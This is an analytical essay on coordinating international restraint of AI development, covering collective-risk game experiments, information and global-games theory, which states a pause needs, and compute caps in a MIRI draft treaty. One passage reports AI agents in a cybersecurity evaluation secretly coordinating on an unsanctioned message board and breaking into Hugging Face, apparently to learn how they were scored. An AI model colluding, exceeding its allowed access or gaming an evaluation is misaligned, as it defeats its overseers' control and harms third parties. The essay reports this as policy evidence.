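Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did not significantly lower contributions when the average threshold was 100 tokens, half of everything the players had, because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier games of this kind. It covered half of what a group could give, whereas in the first experiment it covered all of it. In their model, a group acting as one would have given about $107 under uncertainty instead of $120 in the first experiment, but about 119 tokens instead of 100 in the second, because giving a little more made the group much safer. The groups facing uncertainty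 gave roughly what the model predicts for a group acting as one, so there was no reason for their contributions to fall. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and it doesn't explain why players acted for the group when the selfish equilibrium was only about 66 tokens.

When the threshold averaged 150, uncertainty about it clearly did harm, reducing the share of groups that succeeded from 64 percent to 28 percent. But more than a third of groups failed even when they knew the threshold, so removing the uncertainty would not have been enough to ensure success, because the target itself was demanding.

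Groups gave sharply more after being warned that the threshold was higher than previously thought. In the second half, they gave significantly more than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. By the end, however, both sets of groups had given about the same in total, and the warned groups were not significantly more likely to reach 150.

Warned groups probably struggled partly because they had too few rounds left to contribute enough. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds. First-half contributions were consistent with a prediction of about 60 tokens, so a typical warned group would have needed 90 of the remaining 100 to reach 150. Because the threshold could be as high as 165, it would have needed 105 to be certain of safety, which was impossible. The extra contributions still helped if the old estimate was right, since every group with the more precise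 warning reached 100 tokens, compared with 80 percent of unwarned groups.

The players' second pledges predicted their contributions much better than their first pledges did. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that governments should have to replace their climate pledges when such a warning arrives.

### Paying to find out

The players in these experiments received their information free, all at once, and from a source they had no reason to doubt. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to pay for research into a threshold, and others may learn the results late, inaccurately or not at all. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* explores this with an evolutionary model, in which simulated players tend to copy strategies that earn more. In groups of eight, players choose whether to contribute a tenth of their endowment. If too few contribute, each player loses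 everything with some probability. Before deciding, a player can pay to learn the threshold.

The model's central result is that this knowledge is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing. To see why in the case of the five states, suppose safety is worth 10, the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, and a state expects exactly two others to pause. Its own pause changes the outcome only if the threshold is three.

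- If a pause costs 3, the state will not pause blindly, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 10 is worth only 2. If it knew the threshold, it would pause when the number was three and gain 7. That happens one time in five, so the knowledge is worth 1.4.
- If a pause costs 1.5, the state will pause without knowing the threshold. Knowledge would spare it a useless pause four times in five, which is worth 1.2.

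In the first case, the state would gain from pausing at some thresholds and lose at others. The gains can't outweigh the losses, or the state would have paused without the information. The losses can't exceed what the state gives up by pausing, so the information can't be worth more than that. In the second case, information can only prevent wasted pauses, so the same limit holds.

The example also shows that knowing the threshold is not always good for the group. When a pause costs 1.5 and nobody knows which of the five possible thresholds is right, the only equilibrium is for all five states to pause. If they all learn that the threshold is three, two of them can safely go ahead, and they again have to settle which two. They might also end up in the equilibrium where nobody pauses.

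In the simulations, cheap information, priced at a tenth of the cost of contributing, raised the groups' success at almost every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, groups did worse than if nobody could buy it. Few players bought it at that price, and those who did were paying more than it could be worth to them. Even cheap information did little to raise payoffs in most versions. The buyers followed a crude rule, contributing according to whether the threshold was above or below a fixed number, without considering whether their own contribution was likely to be decisive. Even before subtracting the price of the information, they earned less than they would have from the better of two fixed strategies, always contributing or never contributing. Their groups still benefited, because several informed contributions together often determined whether the group reached the threshold.

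When one buyer's information reached the whole group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk, but some players waited for others to buy. At low risk, buyers earned less than these free riders, but at higher risk they earned more because groups without a buyer often failed. When information could also spread through a network, fewer players bought it, yet more groups succeeded.

Random errors in passing on the threshold did less harm than deliberate falsehoods. When some simulated sources always reported that the threshold was zero, so that nobody needed to contribute, success fell. These sources did up to three times as much damage from the best-connected positions as from random ones. Players who had bought the correct threshold limited the spread, since each of them started a competing chain of correct reports. Success recovered after the false sources were gone, though this took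 up to a few thousand generations of copying. These results come from a hundred simulated players with fixed rules, so they can suggest what could go wrong but not how often it would.

People buy such information when they can. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) paired participants in a laboratory at the University of Groningen. Each had 10 units and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10, which one player could reach alone, or 20, which required both players to contribute all their units. For a small fee, a player could get a private signal about the threshold that was right 90 percent of the time.

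Pairs succeeded 27 percent of the time without signals, 39 percent when players could buy them, and 50 percent when each player could also see whether the other had bought one. Players never saw each other's signals, so the last increase came only from knowing whether the partner had bought one. Players gave more when paired with a fellow buyer and less when paired with someone who had not bought a signal. When both had bought signals, they succeeded 69 percent of the time if they could see this and 54 percent if they could not.

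Cooperation is easiest in pairs, so these gains may shrink in larger groups. Stangenberg and Xu also cite an experiment by Deb and colleagues with groups of four whose members faced different risks. In that experiment, buying information had negative effects, partly because players didn't revise their beliefs enough.

### Guessing what the others believe

Two buyers in the Groningen experiment had an 82 percent chance of seeing the same signal. A buyer whose signal pointed to the high threshold therefore had to consider that the other might have seen the opposite signal and might hold back. In theory, this worry persists even as signals become more accurate.

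Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved the basic result for two players. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain it with an example. Two parties each decide whether to join a project. A party that joins gets θ if the other joins too, and θ − 1 if it doesn't. A party that stays out gets nothing. If both know that θ is 0.3, there are two equilibria, one where both join and one where both stay out, because each wants to do what the other does.

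Now suppose that neither party sees θ itself. Each has a private estimate with a small error and doesn't know the other's. A party whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever it expects the other to do. If a party's estimate is barely above 0, there is about an even chance that the other's is below 0 and that the other will stay out. Joining is then worth roughly 0 − ½, so this party stays out too. A party with a slightly higher estimate must allow for the other staying out for that reason, so it also stays out, and the same argument repeats for higher estimates up to ½. A party whose estimate is above 1 joins regardless, and similar reasoning runs downward from 1 to ½. Each party therefore joins only if its estimate is above ½.

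With estimates of 0.3, both parties therefore stay out, although they would both gain by joining together and may both be almost certain of this. More accurate estimates don't help, because a party whose estimate is at the cutoff still thinks the other's is equally likely to be just above or just below it, however small the errors are.

The doubt gets worse when success takes many participants. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, Morris and Shin (2002) consider a large group whose members have slightly different private costs. A member whose cost is at the cutoff for joining regards every possible turnout as equally likely. If success is worth 1 and takes two thirds of the group, that member sees a one-in-three chance of success and joins only if joining costs less than a third. In general, the cost has to be below 1 minus the share needed.

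The same reasoning applies to five states that must all pause. A state at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or four of the others will pause, so it sees a one-in-five chance that all four will. If safety is worth 10, it pauses only if pausing costs less than 2. At a cost of 3, no state pauses, even though each knows exactly how many must pause and would gain 7 if all did. The reasoning starts from the assumption that at some conceivable private cost a state would pause whatever the others did, and at another it would refuse whatever they did.

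This theory fits assurance games, where confidence in the others always makes a party more willing to join. It does not carry over directly to games where a party can gain by free riding, such as the three-of-five game, because confidence that enough others will pause can lead a state to stay out. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, note that a threshold public good has the structure the theory requires if the group can exclude non-contributors from the benefit. No one can exclude a state from the benefit of an averted catastrophe, but trade penalties for outsiders, as under the Montreal Protocol, can have a similar effect.

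The laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. Szkup and Trevino (2015), in *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, let players choose how precise a signal to buy. As signals became more precise, players moved towards the outcome that was best for them jointly, rather than the cautious one the theory predicts. Bolle also reports a threshold experiment whose results for a threshold of four contradict the theory. Precise private information may therefore help people more than the theory predicts. Still, the theory is right that private and public information differ. A party can learn about the danger from a private estimate, but with a public announcement it also knows what everyone else has just heard. Morris and Shin use this difference to explain why financial markets react strongly when a central bank announces something that traders already knew.

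### What could narrow the range for AI

To be useful for AI, information would have to reduce doubt about which states could cause the danger from outside an agreement, or about how far members would have to limit development. Counts of advanced chips and data centres can help identify those states. Tests of successively larger models can help members choose a limit by showing at what size dangerous abilities appear, although experts dispute where the limit should lie and better training methods may move it. Governments also learn from accidents, which are harder to ignore than test results.

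In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI*, November 2026).

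The incident makes it harder to believe that developers can always contain their agents, or that agents won't act together without permission. This can make cooperation easier even if the range of possible thresholds stays the same. If an incident doubles the probability that governments give to the danger being real, safety is worth twice as much to them. In the five-state example, where pausing lowers a state's payoff by 2, the value of safety rises from 10 to 20, and restraint can hold with up to ten equally likely thresholds instead of five.

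But the break-in, which involved one company's agents in one evaluation, does not show how many states must act. It does not settle whether a pause by the United States and China would be enough, whether developers elsewhere would soon reach the same point, or how much weaker a model would have to be to pose no such danger. It could even widen the range of possible thresholds. A government that had assumed only a few states mattered might conclude that any country with a capable developer matters. If the number of possible thresholds rose from five to twelve, restraint would still fail in the example, despite the greater fear.

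The break-in was at least public, so every government could learn of it and know that the others had too, which is not true of a secret test or an intelligence report. Governments may still draw different conclusions, since one that wants to go ahead can blame the break-in on one company's carelessness. The Groningen result could be useful here. States may be unwilling to share what they learn about the most capable models, but they could let each other see that they are testing them. Joint tests with published results would go further, because each state would know what the others had seen.

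Getting the information early enough may be the harder problem. The clearest evidence about where a threshold lies will probably come from systems close to it, and the online groups that learnt halfway through that they needed 150 tokens had little room left to catch up.

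## Which states would have to hold back for AI restraint to work?

In the five-state example, a pause by any three states was enough. Proposals for an agreement on superintelligence instead name particular states. Some would start with the United States and China alone. Others add the states that control the production of AI chips, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. One plan has middle powers begin without either the United States or China. Still others hold that every state must take part, because a single holdout could build the dangerous system.

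These answers disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how many unwilling states the willing ones could stop. If one superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe, no state can be allowed to build one, but that doesn't require every state to agree. A state with no AI chips poses little danger for now, and other states may be able to keep chips away from one that wants them.

### The two leaders

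China might seem too far behind in AI for its restraint to matter. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, run in Inner Mongolia by Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer. The site has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

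National totals show a similar gap. Epoch AI's running summary, *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates where AI computing power has gone since 2022, including chips that China makes itself. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bulletin from the bank MUFG, uses Epoch AI's data to count notable recent language models by country.

| | Share of AI computing power since 2022 | Notable language models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 104 |
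| China | about 10% | 62 |
| Everyone else | about 18% | 17 (South Korea 9, Europe 6, United Kingdom 2) |

The American lead in chips is growing. The United States took 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but relies more on weaker ones.

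But Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with much less computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, and their paper includes a draft treaty. If they are roughly right, an American pause without China would achieve very little, and a Chinese pause alone even less.

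It is less clear that restraint by the United States and China would be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with the two paused countries in perhaps a couple of years, though they don't know how far the level at which the two paused would be from superintelligence. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute in a database of leading models, so no other country is close today. But if a tenth of the world's computing power can keep a country within six months of the lead, the 18 percent located outside both countries is a concern.

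That 18 percent is spread over many countries, and foreign companies own part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Some of their data centres are abroad. A government that wanted to use those chips for a national project would have to seize them or get the owner's consent. It could skip some of the work by starting from a model whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produces.

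So a pause by the two leading states, the United States and China, would gain time. Scher and colleagues expect others to join them before long, since few states would want to defy both. Their draft makes the two countries the first members of a governing council and relies on them to bring in other potential developers or suppress those developers' work.

### The states that make the chips

In a separate post about states that refuse to join, MIRI argues that an agreement can work without them if its members control the chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that etch the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which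 feeds data to the processors. Japanese companies supply chipmaking equipment and chemicals. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. Chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China has tried hard to build its own supply, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A smaller country would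 have even less chance of replacing the whole chip supply chain.

This is a better argument for containing small outsiders than for leaving out China. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre that would use no Nvidia chips. Even a few percent of Nvidia's output is enough for some very large clusters.

Taiwan's part is the hardest to replace. If TSMC stopped supplying a country, that country would lose its supply of new chips almost at once. If ASML stopped selling machines, the effect would take longer because existing plants could keep making chips. The coalition might manage without one of these states, since a refusal at any one essential step can in principle stop new chips from reaching outsiders, but it would want all of them in case one abandoned the restrictions.

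Governments may also have less control over these companies than a map of the industry suggests. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a company is based and where it produces. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Hosting a company's headquarters or its production does not by itself give a government control. If an American company designs a chip, a Taiwanese one makes it and a third company runs it in Malaysia, several governments have some influence over how people use it, and each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

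Smugglers also bring chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about eight times the 81,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives for the site in Inner Mongolia. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

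Trade records are also consistent with chip smuggling into China. China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI notes that smuggling estimates leave out the chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

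If China joined, the smugglers would lose their biggest customer, and Chinese officials could help stop them. But members would still have to check who was using chips on their own territory, and monitoring only the largest data centres would not be enough. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest sites operating or under construction account for only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. The MIRI draft therefore requires members to move any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

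### What could go wrong outside the coalition

MIRI concedes that one reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the sacrifices of everyone inside it. While the cautious states slowed down, the others would gain on them. If an outsider rushed to build superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it, those with their own chips might leave the agreement and join the race.

Researchers can also leave the coalition's countries. Fairly few people can advance frontier AI, so even a few of them could greatly help an outside project, and companies could move forbidden research abroad. States that own few chips would then have to hold back too. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI. Better methods developed outside the coalition could also reduce the number of chips needed, although MIRI thinks a state with little computing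 power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.

Small states have their own reasons to stay out. If they joined, they would have to help pay for monitoring non-members, which would cost them more relative to their economies. The cost would be highest at the start, when there would be the most to monitor and the fewest members to share the work. Companies in non-member states could undercut those that had to obey the rules, and companies on both sides would lobby against joining.

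MIRI proposes rewarding members and penalizing outsiders. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips and face trade restrictions, including bans on their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere. If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, the coalition could sabotage it or destroy its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to help disable its large chip clusters over 12 months.

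MIRI cites the treatment of Iran and North Korea as examples. Governments have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea got its weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world has so far lived with that failure, but it could not live with a similar one over superintelligence if a single system were enough to cause a catastrophe. Controls like those used against North Korea would therefore have to work much better for AI, and the main reason to think they might is the narrow chip supply.

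### Starting without the leaders

The plan for middle powers starts from the worry that these states can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. Their remaining option is to ally with a superpower and hope that it still respects their sovereignty after it wins and that its system doesn't kill everyone. Under the plan, they would act together instead, without waiting for the United States or China.

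Their agreement would take effect once the signatories represented at least 20 percent of world GDP and at least 20 percent of world population. Before then, signatories could show they were willing without provoking anyone or giving up much. Once it took effect, they would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond together, moving from sanctions to embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. As membership grew, staying out would do a country more harm, until each superpower could put the other in serious difficulty by joining first.

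The European Union and India together have slightly more than a fifth of both world GDP and world population, so they could bring the agreement into force. They would bring in ASML, but not TSMC or the South Korean memory makers. A coalition could meet both thresholds and still have little control over the chip supply. Countries outside the United States and China have only about 18 percent of the computing power combined, so the members' own restraint would do little to reduce the danger. The plan depends on pressure, which would be much stronger if Taiwan and South Korea joined. The coalition could then cut off most new chips to American companies, but those companies would keep the huge stock they already own.

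The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time. All of them trade with the United States and several rely on it for defence, so it could offer each member a deal for leaving or threaten it with losses for staying. A coalition just above the 20 percent line would be very vulnerable to this. If it consisted of the European Union and India, losing either would bring it below the line. Supporters of the plan admit that its first version didn't address this, and suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. But the penalties would have to outweigh whatever the United States threatened, and smaller states would have to impose them.

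Another difficulty is that a superpower that expected superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Supporters reply that economic measures could at least slow that superpower while the middle powers organised a military deterrent. But on present figures, a coalition like this could do more to bring the leading states into negotiations than to restrain them by itself.

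### Every state

The argument for including every state is the simplest. If any one of about 190 states can cause the catastrophe, every state's restraint is needed, so none can free ride, as in any assurance game. The remaining question is whether each state believes in the danger.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, since building superintelligence would be suicide. The page suggests that people who expect some states to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. At those odds, a leader who weighs outcomes by their probabilities would go ahead if success was worth more than a nineteenth of what survival is worth. The number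 of states willing to hold back therefore depends heavily on what their leaders believe about the danger. For leaders who haven't accepted the argument, the page proposes monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

MIRI is less hopeful about persuasion in *The Coalition* (2025). It describes a plausible world in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, the other is worried enough to hesitate, and some powerful states and companies are still too tempted by the prize to be deterred. The concerned states would then have to make building superintelligence impossible, and MIRI compares them to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union.

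Collective restraint is harder to achieve when more states could build the system. Suppose that each capable state is 99 percent likely to refrain, whatever the others do. If there are ten such states, the chance that they all refrain is about 90 percent. If there are 190, it is about 15 percent. Today the number is probably nearer ten, or even lower, so a small coalition can seem sufficient to someone thinking about the present and hopeless to someone thinking about a later date, when more states may be capable.

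### Members that others can replace

In climate coalitions, regions that are often pivotal, such as Europe, the United States and China, have more reason to cooperate than those the others can replace, as Emmerling and colleagues found. The simplest version of their theory shows why. Let *L* be the combined loss that a catastrophe would cause the members each year, and *K* their combined capacity to cut emissions cheaply. The members will avoid the threshold if

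L × K ≥ G,

where *G* grows with the square of the cut required. Suppose that one large region has a capacity of 4 and would lose 4, and four small regions each have a capacity of 1 and would lose 1:

| Who leaves | L of the rest | K of the rest | L × K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| One small region | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| The large region | 4 | 4 | 16 |

If *G* is 40, the coalition survives the loss of a small region but not of the large one. Each member's share of the burden is its own capacity times *G*/*K*². The large region's share is 2.5, and it stays because it would lose 4 by leaving. A small region's share is about 0.6, and it gains by leaving because the others will avoid the threshold without it. Once one small region has left, a second departure would bring *L* × *K* down to 36, so the remaining small regions also become pivotal and stay.

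A pivotal member may still leave if the catastrophe would harm it too little. If the large region would lose only 2 in the catastrophe, it would not give up 2.5 to avoid it. China was in this position in one of the two larger climate models. An easier target can also increase free riding. When the threshold in that model was 3 degrees of warming instead of 2.5, every region gained by leaving, usually because the others would still have kept warming below the threshold.

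In an AI agreement, the United States is the clearest counterpart of the large region, and China is probably another. Being indispensable gives each a strong reason to take part, but only if it fears the catastrophe enough. The comparison is less reliable for small states. When a small region leaves a climate treaty, the others can make up for it by cutting their own emissions further. But a stricter pause in other countries can't make up for one country's superintelligence project. The others can only deny the project chips, sabotage it or attack it, so the agreement can do without a small state only as long as they can do that.

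### As the cost falls

Two governments could agree that five members would be enough and still disagree about which five. A government that thinks chips are decisive would want Taiwan and the Netherlands, while one that worries more about researchers moving abroad would want the countries most likely to take them in. Either list might also be outdated a few years after the treaty is signed.

Suppose that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A system that needs all of Colossus 2 today would then fit on Horinger's present chips in about two and a half years. After five years, it would need roughly 5,000 H100s, which would cost about $150 million at the 2025 price. Many governments and hundreds of companies could afford that. If a ban on the relevant research slowed the yearly reduction to 20 percent, the system would take about twelve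 years to fit at Horinger instead of two and a half. Which states must join therefore depends on whether the members can slow research as well as control chips, and MIRI gives this as a reason to start building the coalition soon.

The number of states that would have to hold back also depends on the training limit they choose. Running for a hundred days at ordinary efficiency, about 300 H100s could complete the largest training run that the MIRI draft permits. Far more than a handful of states already have enough chips to exceed that limit, and they would have to hold back if keeping the world safe requires a limit that low.

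## How much restraint on AI would be enough?

Proposals for an AI treaty usually limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Limiting what a system can do would be more direct, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Once tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model already exists and someone may have copied it. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. The largest runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit abilities, but use compute as the available proxy.

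### What training compute misses

Developers can get more ability from the same training compute by using better algorithms or better data. One way is to train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

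Developers can also use more inference, the computing a model does when people use it, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. None of the legal thresholds it reviews, including those in the European Union's AI Act, imposes obligations on inference. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a treaty might still catch the most dangerous cases, because they may need a large cluster that inspectors already watch.

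Some research needs few chips. Scher and colleagues concede that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need far less computing, and that their agreement would fail if it succeeded. A few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue such an approach, and foreign intelligence services might not notice them.

### The numbers in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets four limits:

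| What it limits | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the run and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who can monitor it |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Chips in one place or network | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must register the chips and keep them in a monitored facility |

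The ban on new training starts slightly below the compute used to train some leading models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Scher and colleagues expected models below the cap to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many are free to download, so a treaty can't recall them, but the limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP had so far seemed harmless.

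The chip limit helps enforce the other limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret run at the 10²⁴ cap would be impractical. The chip limit protects the 10²³ limit on existing models much less well, because a cluster too small to require registration could reach it in about ten weeks.

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose low limits because a limit set too high could do enormous harm. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog and gives a chip limit of eight H100s. The published draft sets the limit at 16, partly because smaller clusters are hard to find, but says it might have to return to eight. The limit therefore depends on what inspectors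 can enforce as well as on where danger might begin. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its numbers as best guesses that readers should treat "only as guesses".

Other drafters have guessed at different limits on AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which state limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while separate proposals by Miotti and Aguirre would ban it above 10²⁷. Across all four proposals, the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

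### A fixed cap loosens every year

Suppose Miotti and Aguirre are right about today's methods, and a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A treaty caps training at 10²⁴ and never changes the number. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the system will need

10²⁷ / *g*ᵗ FLOP.

It fits under the cap once *g*ᵗ reaches 1,000, which takes 3 / log₁₀ *g* years.

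Epoch AI's best guess for *g* in February 2026 was about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives a final estimate of 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The draft agreement uses an older estimate of 3, from a study that covered only pre-training, the first stage of training.

| Yearly factor | Years until the system fits under the cap (10²⁴) | Years until it needs no approval (10²²) |
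|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 17 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the cap has already lost much of its margin, because a training run just below 10²⁴ FLOP would now achieve roughly what took 10²⁵ when MIRI published the draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by then. Using more compute for inference could weaken the cap further. If it can replace 99 percent of training compute, as in the example from *Beyond Training*, the effect is equivalent to two years of progress at a factor of 10 a year.

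To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to divide it by *g* every year. If *g* is 10, the cap would fall to 10²² after two years, which 16 unregistered H100s can reach in a week. The chip limit would then have to shrink as well, from 16 H100s to about a sixth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers. If *g* is 3, the limits would reach these levels in about four years.

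The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. If the ban cut the yearly factor from 10 to 1.5, the system in the example would take 17 years instead of three to fit under the cap. But Scher calls verifying such a ban one of the plan's big question marks.

### How far to trust the factor

These estimates are based on few models, because developers often keep their training compute secret and tests soon become too easy to measure progress. Epoch AI reports that relaxing one assumption could make the rate in an earlier paper up to nine times slower. Scher fitted a separate trend for each level of ability and got yearly factors from about 2 to about 30,000. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as unreliable.

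Still, people who disagree about the method can make similar predictions. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* starts from a September 2025 DeepSeek model that took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later, someone would be able to match it with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A critic who thought the analysis was unreliable predicted 3 × 10²³. Both figures are well under the draft's cap, although the DeepSeek model was well over it.

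A cap on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs grow. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison, its advantage over an older design grew from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if training compute had not grown. But the experiments behind these findings stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft's cap, and Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

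Estimates like Scher's also measure how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached, often by learning from the leader's model. If the treaty stops anyone from reaching a dangerous level first, there will be no such model to learn from. For both reasons, a factor of 10 or 20 may be too high for a world under a cap. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and another such discovery could use up years of margin with little warning.

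### What each proposal assumes about danger

The weakest proposals leave developers free to continue. In his newsletter, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes strategies for the United States. One relies on voluntary commitments, independent evaluation, incident reporting and preparation for accidents. This strategy makes sense if danger builds gradually, so that outside testers or small accidents reveal it while people can still respond. It would fail if the first clear sign of danger came from a system that no one could stop.

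Some proposals prepare for a slowdown without starting one. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and developing ways to monitor them, so that governments can restrain AI later if they decide to. These proposals assume there is still time to build the tools before the point of no return. Barnett warns that nobody can say where that point is, and that governments may recognise it only after passing it.

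A pause above some level of ability assumes that danger begins at an ability people can name and test for. The usual candidate is the ability to automate AI research, because a system that can do this might help create more dangerous successors even if it could do little harm itself. But tests often miss important abilities, according to Barnett, and a pause that begins after a test finds the ability in a model comes too late to prevent that model's creation. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Governments would then have to control the use of chips for running models as well as for training them, which is much harder.

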